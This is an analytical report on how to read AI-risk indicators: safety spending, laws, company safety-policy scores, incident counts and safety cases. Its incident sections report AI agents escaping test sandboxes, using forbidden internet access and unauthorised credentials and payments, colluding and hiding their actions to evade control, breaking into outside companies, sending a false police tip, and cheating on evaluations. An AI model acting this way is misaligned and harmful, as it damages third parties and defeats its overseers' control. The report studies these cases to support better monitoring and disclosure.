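Ren and colleagues describe three ways capability work comes to count as safety work. People assume that whatever a safety team or a famous safety researcher publishes is about safety. Companies present capability work as safety work because they want to look responsible. And researchers describe their projects in terms of safety because grantmakers pay for it. This last incentive directly affects the spending data, because more safety funding gives more people a reason to use the label. Grants and safety papers could then rise together without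 much change in what researchers do.

A high correlation suggests that the improvement would probably have come anyway, so safety money might achieve more elsewhere. The problem may still be important, since a model that stops repeating false medical advice is safer in that respect. A low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. Because the study covered only 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 70%, although the results near 80% are safely above the threshold.

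Ren and colleagues go further and call alignment theory a counterproductive guide for research. Their data do not support so broad a conclusion, because they tested benchmarks, not the theories or techniques behind them. They also left out transparency research, which had no well-established benchmarks. Interpretability, the main part of transparency research, accounts for 657 of the 2,328 safety papers at the conferences, more than any other group. Ren and colleagues' advice to report each new safety benchmark's correlation with capability is easier to accept, and following it would make safety spending easier to judge.

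### More protection or more alarm?

Suppose the definitions are settled and safety spending really has tripled. The optimistic reading is that more people are looking for flaws, building monitors and testing models, so a given level of capability is less dangerous than it would otherwise have been. On this reading, higher spending should lower estimates of the risk.

Spending on safety research can also rise because people are frightened. OpenAI's monitoring is an example. Xataka reports that OpenAI's models had been doing things they were not supposed to do, most notably in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, and that the company halted part of the training of a new model. The extra spending on monitoring probably makes OpenAI's systems safer. But an outsider who learned only that OpenAI had started to pay for so much monitoring should become more worried, because the spending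 shows that OpenAI thinks there is a lot to monitor.

Grants can also rise because a funder's assets gain value. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth consists largely of its stake in OpenAI, so it can afford to give more when investors value the company more highly, which they tend to do when its models improve. Safety spending may then follow capabilities and add little information to the capability data.

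These explanations have different implications for risk estimates. Suppose that grants triple in 60% of the futures that end in catastrophe, because people see trouble coming, and in 50% of those that do not. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so someone who put the risk of catastrophe at 10% should raise that estimate to 11.8% after seeing grants triple. If the protective effect of spending is stronger and the two percentages are swapped, the same person should lower the estimate to 8.5%. Two people who agree on every spending figure could therefore update in opposite directions, though neither would change their estimate much.

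Spending on safety research is a more useful indicator when we know why it changed. An increase that follows an incident is more likely to reflect alarm than one that a company planned years earlier. A cut does not necessarily mean that risk has fallen. OpenAI, for example, disbanded its superalignment team although the problem the team worked on had not been solved.

### What the money buys

How much safety spending lowers risk depends on the problems researchers solve with it, and very little evidence connects the amount spent to the problems solved. In the draft prospectus, even Anthropic, which knows more about its own research than any outsider, calls the returns on its safety investments unclear.

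Papers are the easiest research output to compare with spending, and the two seem only loosely connected. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a known link to a safety organisation or funder. In 2026 only 150 of 954 did, although the method misses some links. Most of the growth therefore came from researchers outside the funded organisations. Early grants may have drawn these researchers in by making the subject respectable, or they may have come anyway once language models became important. The counts fit both explanations, and they don't measure whether the papers solved anything.

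Better measures of results exist, but usually without matching figures for spending. One is the time that the UK AI Security Institute's experts need to get past a model's safeguards, which has risen sharply. Dividing that increase by the cost of the safeguards would approximate the return on spending, but developers' costs are not public. OpenAI's monitoring has a publicly known cost, but its benefit is unclear. Anthropic's monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions its agents made in August, or over 21,000 actions, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many would have done harm.

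Each dollar may also achieve less than it used to. The OpenAI Foundation expects to give its $250 million with two people working on AI safety grants, while Coefficient Giving has 70 people to give its $1 billion. If good projects or people to assess them are scarce, results will grow more slowly than spending.

Without data, economists can at least model how safety spending affects risk. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a developer that divides its computing power between capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is lower to begin with. Also taking computing power from capabilities research would lower the probability by at most one more percentage point.

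The extra safety research removes roughly half of the danger in both cases, as measured by the cumulative hazard that Gan's regulator tries to minimise. The cumulative hazard is the danger added up over time, and it equals −ln(1 − P) for a probability of catastrophe P. It falls from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second. But to get these numbers, Gan had to assume how quickly computing power produces safety knowledge and how much that knowledge reduces the danger. Funders would need to measure both before they could calculate a return on safety spending.

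## What do new laws and company safety policies tell us about risk?

Little is public about what AI companies spend on safety, but governments publish their laws and many developers publish their safety policies. It is easier to count these documents than to work out how strict they are, and even a strict new rule may be a sign that the danger has grown.

### Counting laws

G20 countries passed no AI laws in 2016 and 11 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. American states passed fewer than 10 in 2020 and 150 in 2025. The number of US federal AI regulations rose from one in 2016 to 58 in 2025. The number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from 5 in 2017 to 131 in 2023, then fell to 102 in 2025.

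Politicians clearly pay far more attention to AI than they used to, but the number of new laws and regulations is a poor measure of protection. Stanford HAI warns that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones. The totals also count measures that aren't safety rules the same as those that are. The 58 federal regulations of 2025 include an executive order that replaced the previous administration's policy on safe AI with one of removing barriers to innovation, and another that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

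Counting state laws has the same problem. Montana's Right to Compute Act limits the government's power to restrict computing. Texas legislators dropped most of the obligations on private companies from their AI law before passing it, and Colorado postponed the main deadlines in its law after passing it. Neither change affects the count. Many of the other state laws address problems such as deepfakes and mental health chatbots, which are real but have little to do with catastrophe.

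Congressional hearings are no better as a guide to risk. The number of witnesses fell by more than a fifth from 2023 to 2025, while AI capabilities were growing quickly. Industry's share of witnesses has nearly tripled since 2017, to 37%. Both figures may reflect whom Congress wants to hear from more than how dangerous the technology is.

### What the strictest rules require

Of the hundreds of state laws, three apply specifically to frontier developers: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* explains that all three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use. Together, they therefore come close to a national standard.

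These laws can also come to cover more models without a new vote, which a count of laws would not show. Only a handful of models exceed the threshold today, but analysts project that about 30 will by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, audits and penalties, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* and EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*. The table's last column covers a federal arrangement that is formally voluntary.

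| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Federal "voluntary framework" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | In stages, 2027 and 2028 | Mid-2026 |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | The same, plus a yearly independent audit | Give the government early access to top models |
| Time allowed for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk | Not public |
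| Sanction | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None on paper, but officials have held back models |

Illinois goes furthest of the three states because of its audits. It also defines incidents unusually broadly. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* notes that developers must report a model, even if nobody has been hurt, when it deceives them outside a test to escape their control and this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

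The fines are small. Illinois reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them. California's fines apply when a company breaks its own safety framework, so a company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also points out that California's law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

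The federal framework began with an executive order in June 2026. Under section 3(c), nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing. But *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, observes that the same section sets up a government benchmark for deciding when a model has become dangerous, which a licensing system would need.

The government soon acted as if it had such a system. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, then let them return on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request and released it publicly on 9 July. Foundation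 for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites these two cases as proof that the order had created an involuntary approval system. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only" and says the administration reportedly finalised it in August without publishing it.

So the arrangement with the least legal force has had the most visible effect on which models people can use, yet a count of laws would leave it out. Its weakness is that officials can apply it differently from one month to the next, and outsiders cannot check it because they have not seen the rule.

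Congress may replace the current practice with something firmer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which would in effect put the current practice into law. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Despite these differences, each would add only one to a count of new laws.

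### Scoring company policies

Researchers who want to measure strictness instead of volume have to read the documents and grade them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by a team at the non-profit SaferAI, does this for 12 companies. The team took 65 criteria from risk management in fields such as nuclear power and aviation, and sorted them into four dimensions:

- **Risk identification:** how the company finds known and unknown risks and works out how they could lead to harm.
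- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk the company will accept, and which measurements would show that it is near the limit.
- **Risk treatment:** the safeguards, and how the company checks that they work.
- **Risk governance:** who decides, who oversees the decision and what the public learns.

Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total. Within each dimension, the team weighted the criteria by how important it judged them to be. Scorers chose from seven levels between 0% and 100%. A score of 25% means that the framework partly addresses the criterion with few details, and 75% means that it gives substantial detail with minor gaps. Two researchers did the first scoring, and two more checked it for consistency.

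One criterion is whether the company has an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic got 75% because its framework describes such a post in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 got 25% for mentioning a similar role without explaining it. The median score was 0%.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The team deliberately set an aspirational standard, so 34% does not mean that Anthropic has done a third of what safety requires. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would get 54% overall. This figure is more useful because it shows that companies could do much better by adopting what their peers already do.

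The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The July edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators cover more than written policies, ranging from test results to whistleblower protection. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June, including a survey that five of the companies completed. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best.

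The panel's experts graded each domain as a whole, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades. Anthropic, for example, got a B− for its safety framework. Reviewers praised its detailed thresholds and its Responsible Scaling Officer role, but one thought Anthropic had weakened safety frameworks across the industry by retreating from an earlier promise to pause.

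No company did better than a C+ overall, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Letter grades can exaggerate small changes. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 below the cutoff for a C+.

### The same companies in two rankings

Five companies appear in both assessments:

| Company | SaferAI score | Institute's grade for safety framework | Institute's overall grade |
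|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ (1.32) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C (2.01) |
| xAI | 16% | D | F (0.65) |

The order is the same except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. SaferAI's team prefers Meta's framework because it sets out concrete threat scenarios and more detailed plans for monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on vague wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

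*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* attributes such differences to its narrow focus on written commitments, since other ratings also give credit for things like research. That can't be the whole explanation, because the institute grades safety frameworks separately, using SaferAI's own list of indicators, and its panel still put Google DeepMind ahead. The two groups may have read different versions, since Google DeepMind has since extended its framework to cover more risks, or the experts may have weighted the indicators differently. A gap of one percentage point is also too small to tell us much.

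The broad agreement between the two assessments is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, so the two could easily share blind spots. Readers also can't combine the scores into one series, because one group gave a framework a third of the available marks and the other gave the same framework a B−.

A better check is to compare the policies with how the models behave. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a set of tests that the start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One measures how often a model cheats to get a good score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and two of Anthropic's models 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. Those results match the policy rankings, but Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than Grok, 62.8%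 of the time, even though both groups rate Google DeepMind's policies much higher than xAI's.

Two of Google DeepMind's other models did best on a second test, which measures whether instructions hidden in a document can hijack a model. A company's policy score is therefore at most a rough guide to how any particular model will behave. This is unsurprising, because these policies mostly concern catastrophic misuse and loss of control, which neither test measures directly.

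### How far to trust the scores

A company's written policy may not match its practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges this, citing xAI, which promised to share test results for its models and then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. A careful company may also write little down, so its policy could understate its precautions. And a framework can earn marks for having a threshold even if the company has set it too high to catch anything.

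SaferAI's team replies that companies should put these commitments in writing so that outsiders can notice when companies break or weaken them. The Future of Life Institute, for example, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models came close to certain red lines. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement. Counting published frameworks would not have revealed this, and scores can reveal it only if someone keeps grading new versions. SaferAI's 34% score for Anthropic applies to a May 2025 policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

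The scores also depend on the weights the raters chose. Anthropic beats OpenAI by one point in SaferAI's scoring because of its lead in governance, 49% to 35%. If governance counted for 19% of the total instead of 25%, and the other dimensions shared the rest equally, the two companies would tie. In the institute's index, the four indicators on safety frameworks together count as much as the ten on sharing information, only because each group forms one domain.

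This matters less for the main finding than for the rankings. No company scored above 50% in any of SaferAI's four dimensions, so no weighting of the dimensions could give any company an overall score above 50%. SaferAI publishes its score and reasons for each company on each criterion, 780 in all, so a reader who disagrees can recalculate the result. The institute's index is harder to rework because the experts chose their own weights and the grades each expert gave are confidential.

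Raters also have their own ties and policy views. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third of 12, ahead of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The institute's panel includes the president of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Two of the index's indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A company that is careful about safety could still reasonably decline to endorse that call.

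Both groups disclose these facts, which helps. Averaging several experts' scores should also reduce the influence of any one person's views, but not of views they share. The obvious test would be inter-rater agreement, but outsiders can't calculate it for either group. SaferAI's reviewers discussed their scores until few disagreements remained, and the institute does not release individual grades.

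Changes in an index's criteria can make comparisons between years misleading. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports on a different index, in which university researchers grade how much companies disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies may well have become more secretive, but the researchers had also added new indicators and graded some companies for the first time, including xAI, which scored 14. The Future of Life Institute's index is more consistent, since 35 of its 37 indicators were carried over from the previous edition.

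### When a new rule is bad news

Even a perfect measure of strictness wouldn't show whether stricter rules signal lower or higher risk. Like higher safety spending, a new rule can mean more protection, more alarm or both. This ambiguity would affect, for example, a forecasting question about whether the United States will require developers to test their most capable models before release by 2030.

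A simple model shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that AI is either hard or easy to control, that nobody yet knows which, and that required testing cuts the chance of catastrophe by a quarter in either case.

| | AI is hard to control | AI is easy to control |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that testing becomes mandatory | 60% | 20% |
| Risk of catastrophe without mandatory testing | 20% | 2% |
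| Risk of catastrophe with mandatory testing | 15% | 1.5% |

Before the government decides whether to make testing mandatory, the estimated overall risk is 6.4%. If it does, a sensible forecaster raises the probability that AI is hard to control from 30% to 56% and the estimated risk to 9.1%, even though the rule itself makes everyone safer. If it does not, the estimate falls to 5.2%.

The result reverses if the government's decision is unrelated to the danger. If the chance of mandatory testing is 40% in both cases, hearing of the rule lowers the estimate from 6.7% to 5.6%. The result also reverses for anyone who already knows how dangerous AI is. With the numbers in the table, someone certain that AI is hard to control would lower their estimate from 17% to 15%, because they learn nothing new about the danger from the rule and adjust only for its protective effect.

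The direction therefore depends on why a government acted and on what the forecaster already knew. Laws often follow trouble. Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis, only after unemployment had peaked at 10%. The federal restrictions of June 2026 came after Anthropic's Mythos system had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, as the Future of Life Institute describes, and the government cited security when it imposed them. Learning of the restrictions was a good reason to become more worried, but much less so for someone who had already read about Mythos in April.

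Illinois is closer to the second version of the model. Its legislators based their bill on California's law, the House passed it unanimously, and OpenAI endorsed it. A law copied from another state is weaker evidence of new danger, so its protective effect should count for more.

Broader questions are even harder to interpret. "Will Congress pass a major AI law by 2030?" could resolve yes because Congress passes the SAFE AI Act, which would probably lower the risk, or because it passes a weak federal standard that overrides stricter state laws, which might raise it. The White House sought such a standard in December 2025.

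The question about required testing is more precise, but it also needs a careful definition. The text of the executive order does not require tests in the United States today, but the Center for American Progress describes a system that more or less requires them in practice. A question writer could avoid the dispute by asking whether a statute makes testing compulsory, or whether the government has delayed a release until officials finished testing.

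### From rules to practice

Measuring what happens after a rule is in place avoids some of these problems. Audits are the most promising measure, partly because independent ones are so rare now. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, with redacted reports made public.

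Some audits may start sooner. On 3 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the Trump administration to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the underlying accord is not binding, but the deadlines are specific enough that anyone can soon check whether the companies met them.

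Hiring an auditor is only a first step, so a better data series would record how many companies have completed an audit, how many serious problems the auditors found and how long the companies took to fix them. How long repairs take is easier to interpret than the number of problems, because a stricter auditor will find more.

Fines are easy to count but hard to interpret, because a year without any could mean that every company complied or that nobody investigated. In Illinois, only the attorney general can bring civil cases, so one office's priorities could determine the number of fines. Publishing the number of investigations alongside the fines would help show which explanation is right.

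The delay between a dangerous capability and a rule that addresses it is a less ambiguous indicator, because a long delay leaves people exposed whatever prompted the rule. It could be measured from when a developer first restricts a model because of its capabilities to when a requirement takes effect. By that measure, the delay between Mythos and the federal restrictions was about two months. Illinois's audits will begin almost 18 months after the governor signed the law, and Hashim and colleagues report that most of the SAFE AI Act would also take 18 months to come into force. If METR's trend continues, the length of tasks AI can complete will grow about nineteenfold over 18 months.

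Responding quickly also has drawbacks. The two-month response relies on an unpublished framework that officials can change at will, whereas the Illinois law gives companies fixed duties and time to find competent auditors. The delay is therefore most informative when reported alongside what the rule requires, and a shorter delay would be clear progress only if the requirements stayed as strict.

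## Do incidents and near misses give a clearer warning?

Laws often follow incidents, so it may be simpler to track the incidents themselves. A break-in by an AI agent is clearly a bad sign, unlike a new law or a larger safety budget.

An AI incident can be a lagging indicator of a small harm and a leading indicator of a larger one, like a chemical leak that comes before an explosion. If an AI agent wipes a company's customer records, the data is already gone, but the same fault might later affect an agent that helps to run a power grid. A near miss, in which something goes wrong but does no harm, comes earlier still. According to *Influence of communication determinants on safety commitment in a high-risk workplace*, some researchers count only events as near misses, while others include unsafe conditions that have not yet led to an event.

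### Do near misses predict accidents?

If a crane's sling breaks and drops its load onto an empty factory floor, workers can report the near miss so that their employer checks the other slings before one fails above someone. The theory behind such reporting dates from 1929, when Herbert Heinrich proposed that for every major accident there are 29 minor accidents and 300 near misses. This ratio was only an estimate, according to *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for Indian intensive care units, though safety managers often call it a law.

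There is better evidence for acting on near misses than for using their number to measure danger. *Relationship Between Companies' Responses to Near-Miss Reports and Turnover Intentions of Workers* cites several studies in which investigating near misses and fixing their causes reduced serious accidents. But a factory with 600 reported near misses is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one with 300, because it may have more workers, or workers who trust their managers enough to report.

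Near misses should predict accidents best when both have the same causes. When a worn sling drops its load, it is a matter of luck whether the load lands on an empty floor or on a person. But a refinery could halve the number of cut fingers without making an explosion any less likely. Similarly, we may learn something about the risk of loss of control when an agent gets round a small restriction, but we learn almost nothing about it when a chatbot gets a train time wrong.

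Near misses preceded the best-known AI incident of 2026. In July, OpenAI's models got out of the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that in late May one of the company's teams had noticed an agent using an improvised message board, as well as some forbidden internet access. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. The tests resumed, and the agents broke into Hugging Face within days.

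OpenAI later searched the records of a training run that contributed to the main model, and found that serious cases of unauthorised messaging between agents had become more common as the run went on. Tracking that rate might have given the company weeks of warning. But OpenAI tuned the search after it knew what to look for, and nobody knows how often the same rate rises without a break-in afterwards.

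### Warning levels for loss of control

Analysts could interpret such signs using the warning levels that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The levels are based on "indications and warning", a method that dates from the Cold War, when American analysts used it to anticipate missile launches and troop deployments.

The seven indicators are scheming (pursuing the wrong goals while appearing to comply), manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, goal misgeneralisation and drift. Goal misgeneralisation means that a model learns an aim that works in training but turns out to be the wrong one elsewhere. Drift is a gradual loss of good behaviour after release. Documented cases of these behaviours determine the warning level:

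| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0: Baseline | No cases anywhere |
| 1: Low | Cases only in research or controlled tests |
| 2: Medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that point to the same indicator |
| 3: High | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators together |
| 4: Severe | Widespread incidents in real use; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
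| 5: Emergency | Controls fail, corrections do not work, and there is harm at scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level. Two cases from 2026 show how hard it would be to agree on one.

The Hugging Face break-in meets most of the criteria for Level 4. The agents took credentials they had no right to use and worked together to get round human control. Some also tried to conceal their behaviour, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026). Those actions match at least three indicators, and Hugging Face suffered a real breach. The case might seem to belong at Level 1 because it began in internal tests, mainly of a model that OpenAI did not plan to release, but the tests were hardly controlled if the agents could break into another company's servers.

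The missing criterion is widespread incidents in real use. The scheme separates its criteria with semicolons and "and/or", so it is unclear whether a case must meet all of them. Level 4 seems the better reading, because a warning scale is not much use if it leaves out serious harm from models that are not yet on sale. Level 5 seems too high, because OpenAI could still stop the agents.

The second case is much smaller. On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The model's assignment was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The police later found the tip in their spam records and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it.

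Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone. Someone who accepts this may see no deception and rate the event Level 1 at most. But the AI system gave false information to a real police force, and judged by that effect, the event is closer to an isolated incident at Level 2.

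Analysts could argue that both cases, together with the others that developers disclosed in 2026, show a consistent pattern and so justify Level 3. Because the scale combines how serious a case is with how common such cases are, its users need to decide whether they are rating one event or the state of the world.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June but the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. Another made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it.

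Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models breaking into three real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. At first Anthropic considered this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, after finding a fourth case, it concluded instead that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. In October it added milder cases, including the police tip and the submission of a real government form.

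CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, both from 2026, report similar break-ins by Meta's and Google's models.

The time between an event and its disclosure varied from days to months:

| Case | Happened | Developer found it | Developer disclosed it | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
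| OpenAI: Hugging Face break-in | From 11 July | 19–20 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| Anthropic: false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October | 12 weeks |
| OpenAI: cryptocurrency payment | 26 June | September | Mid-October | About 16 weeks |
| Anthropic: break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | September | About 8 months |

Most of the delay in disclosing an incident can come before anyone notices it. Anthropic took 72 days to find the police tip and another 11 to disclose it. A legal deadline of 72 hours or 15 days would not shorten the first period if it starts at discovery. Victims may not notice either. Anthropic contacted two of the first three organisations that its models had broken into, and neither had detected the activity.

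These delays distort any graph of incidents over time. If analysts plot incidents by disclosure date, OpenAI's record looks worst in the autumn, although most of its cases date from May and June. If they plot them by event date, the most recent months tend to look safest because some incidents from those months haven't been found yet.

### Why the count misleads

The number of published incidents is the product of four quantities:

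published incidents = tasks × incidents per task × share detected × share published

The total number of known incidents can rise because people use AI for more tasks or because better monitoring detects a larger share of incidents. Only the number of incidents per task measures how the models behave. Anthropic found its fourth break-in only when it searched transcripts that its first review had missed. Outsiders can also add to the total, as reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026).

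The share of incidents a company publishes depends on how open it is and what it considers worth reporting. OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had taken over a German coding wiki, where they reportedly made over 15,000 edits. The company said the case resembled ones it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes the company's newer policy, which gives priority to new mechanisms and to findings that challenge assumptions about safety.

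That is a sensible way to choose warning shots, which are alarming events short of catastrophe that show a feared failure is real. But the method is poorly suited to tracking how often failures happen over time, because a familiar failure could become a hundred times more common without adding to the list. OpenAI warns that its reports are not evidence of how often misalignment occurs, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*.

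The most open company can therefore look the worst. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of the 24 that METR took from public sources, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about its models. Anthropic's models may misbehave more than others, but a simpler explanation is that Anthropic publishes more detail.

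### Turning a count into a rate

Suppose a company's agents become more reliable while its customers use them more and its monitoring improves:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | 10 million | 40 million |
| Actual incidents | 100 | 100 |
| Share that the company detects and publishes | 40% | 80% |
| Published incidents | 40 | 80 |
| Published incidents per million tasks | 4 | 2 |
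| Actual incidents per million tasks | 10 | 2.5 |

The number of published incidents doubles, although the actual number stays the same. The published rate halves and the actual rate falls by three-quarters, but this does not mean that the world is safer. If every incident has the same small chance of turning into a catastrophe, the danger is unchanged, because it depends on the actual number of incidents. If the newer agents are also more capable, each incident may be more dangerous. Companies should therefore publish both the rate, which shows whether the agents are becoming more reliable, and an estimate of the total number of incidents.

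The choice of denominator can greatly change an incident rate. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six led to break-ins, or about one in 23,500. The company later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found a total of seven runs that led to break-ins, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower only because most of the added transcripts had little to do with hacking exercises. The first is more useful because it counts only runs in which a break-in was possible. *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* similarly recommends that hospitals use denominators that suit the type of error, such as doses or procedures.

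Tasks are also getting longer, which gives an agent more opportunities to go wrong in each one. To adjust for this, AI companies could count incidents per hour of agent activity, as employers count injuries per hour worked. They would need to agree on the unit, since some employers report injuries per million hours and others per 200,000, and the same workplace's rate is five times higher per million.

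A better reporting rule would require companies to publish every incident above a fixed level of severity, including repeats, and to state when each one happened and when they found it. Companies should also estimate how many incidents they miss, for example by testing their monitors on known cases. When Anthropic did this, new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event missed the incident that worried the company most, because the reasoning led them to classify the target as simulated. The incidents companies miss may therefore be worse than the ones they publish.

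### What incident databases record

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that summarises news reports and labels each event an incident or a hazard. OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) covers the July break-in. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) appeared three days later and covers much of the same episode, so a count of the monitor's entries could include the break-in twice.

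METR records more about each case, scoring both overreach (how far an agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Of the 44 cases, 25 involve both. METR does not say how many tasks the 44 cases came from, and it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or report.

METR's severity scores may be a better warning than its total number of incidents. The scores depend on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. The first case that routine monitoring could not have caught would be a serious warning, even if the number of incidents fell that year.

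## What is a safety case, and what makes one better than another?

A safety case sets out the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough in a particular use. It does so before anything goes wrong, whereas an incident shows that a safeguard has already failed.

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). They spread after a British committee concluded in the 1970s that detailed safety rules had not made workplaces safe. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) explains that fixed rules encouraged people to comply without thinking, and that many rules were out of date by the time they took effect. Regulators therefore began asking operators to show that their systems were safe. The approach appeals to AI researchers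 because AI changes faster than most industrial technology. Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention safety cases in their safety frameworks.

### A small safety case

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to give serious help with cyberattacks. The table below gives a much smaller version of this argument, with invented scores.

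| Part | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level claim | States what the whole case sets out to support | With the model's help, a technical non-expert still cannot find or exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice |
| Scope | Fixes which system and which use the claim covers | This version of the model, offered only through the developer's own service |
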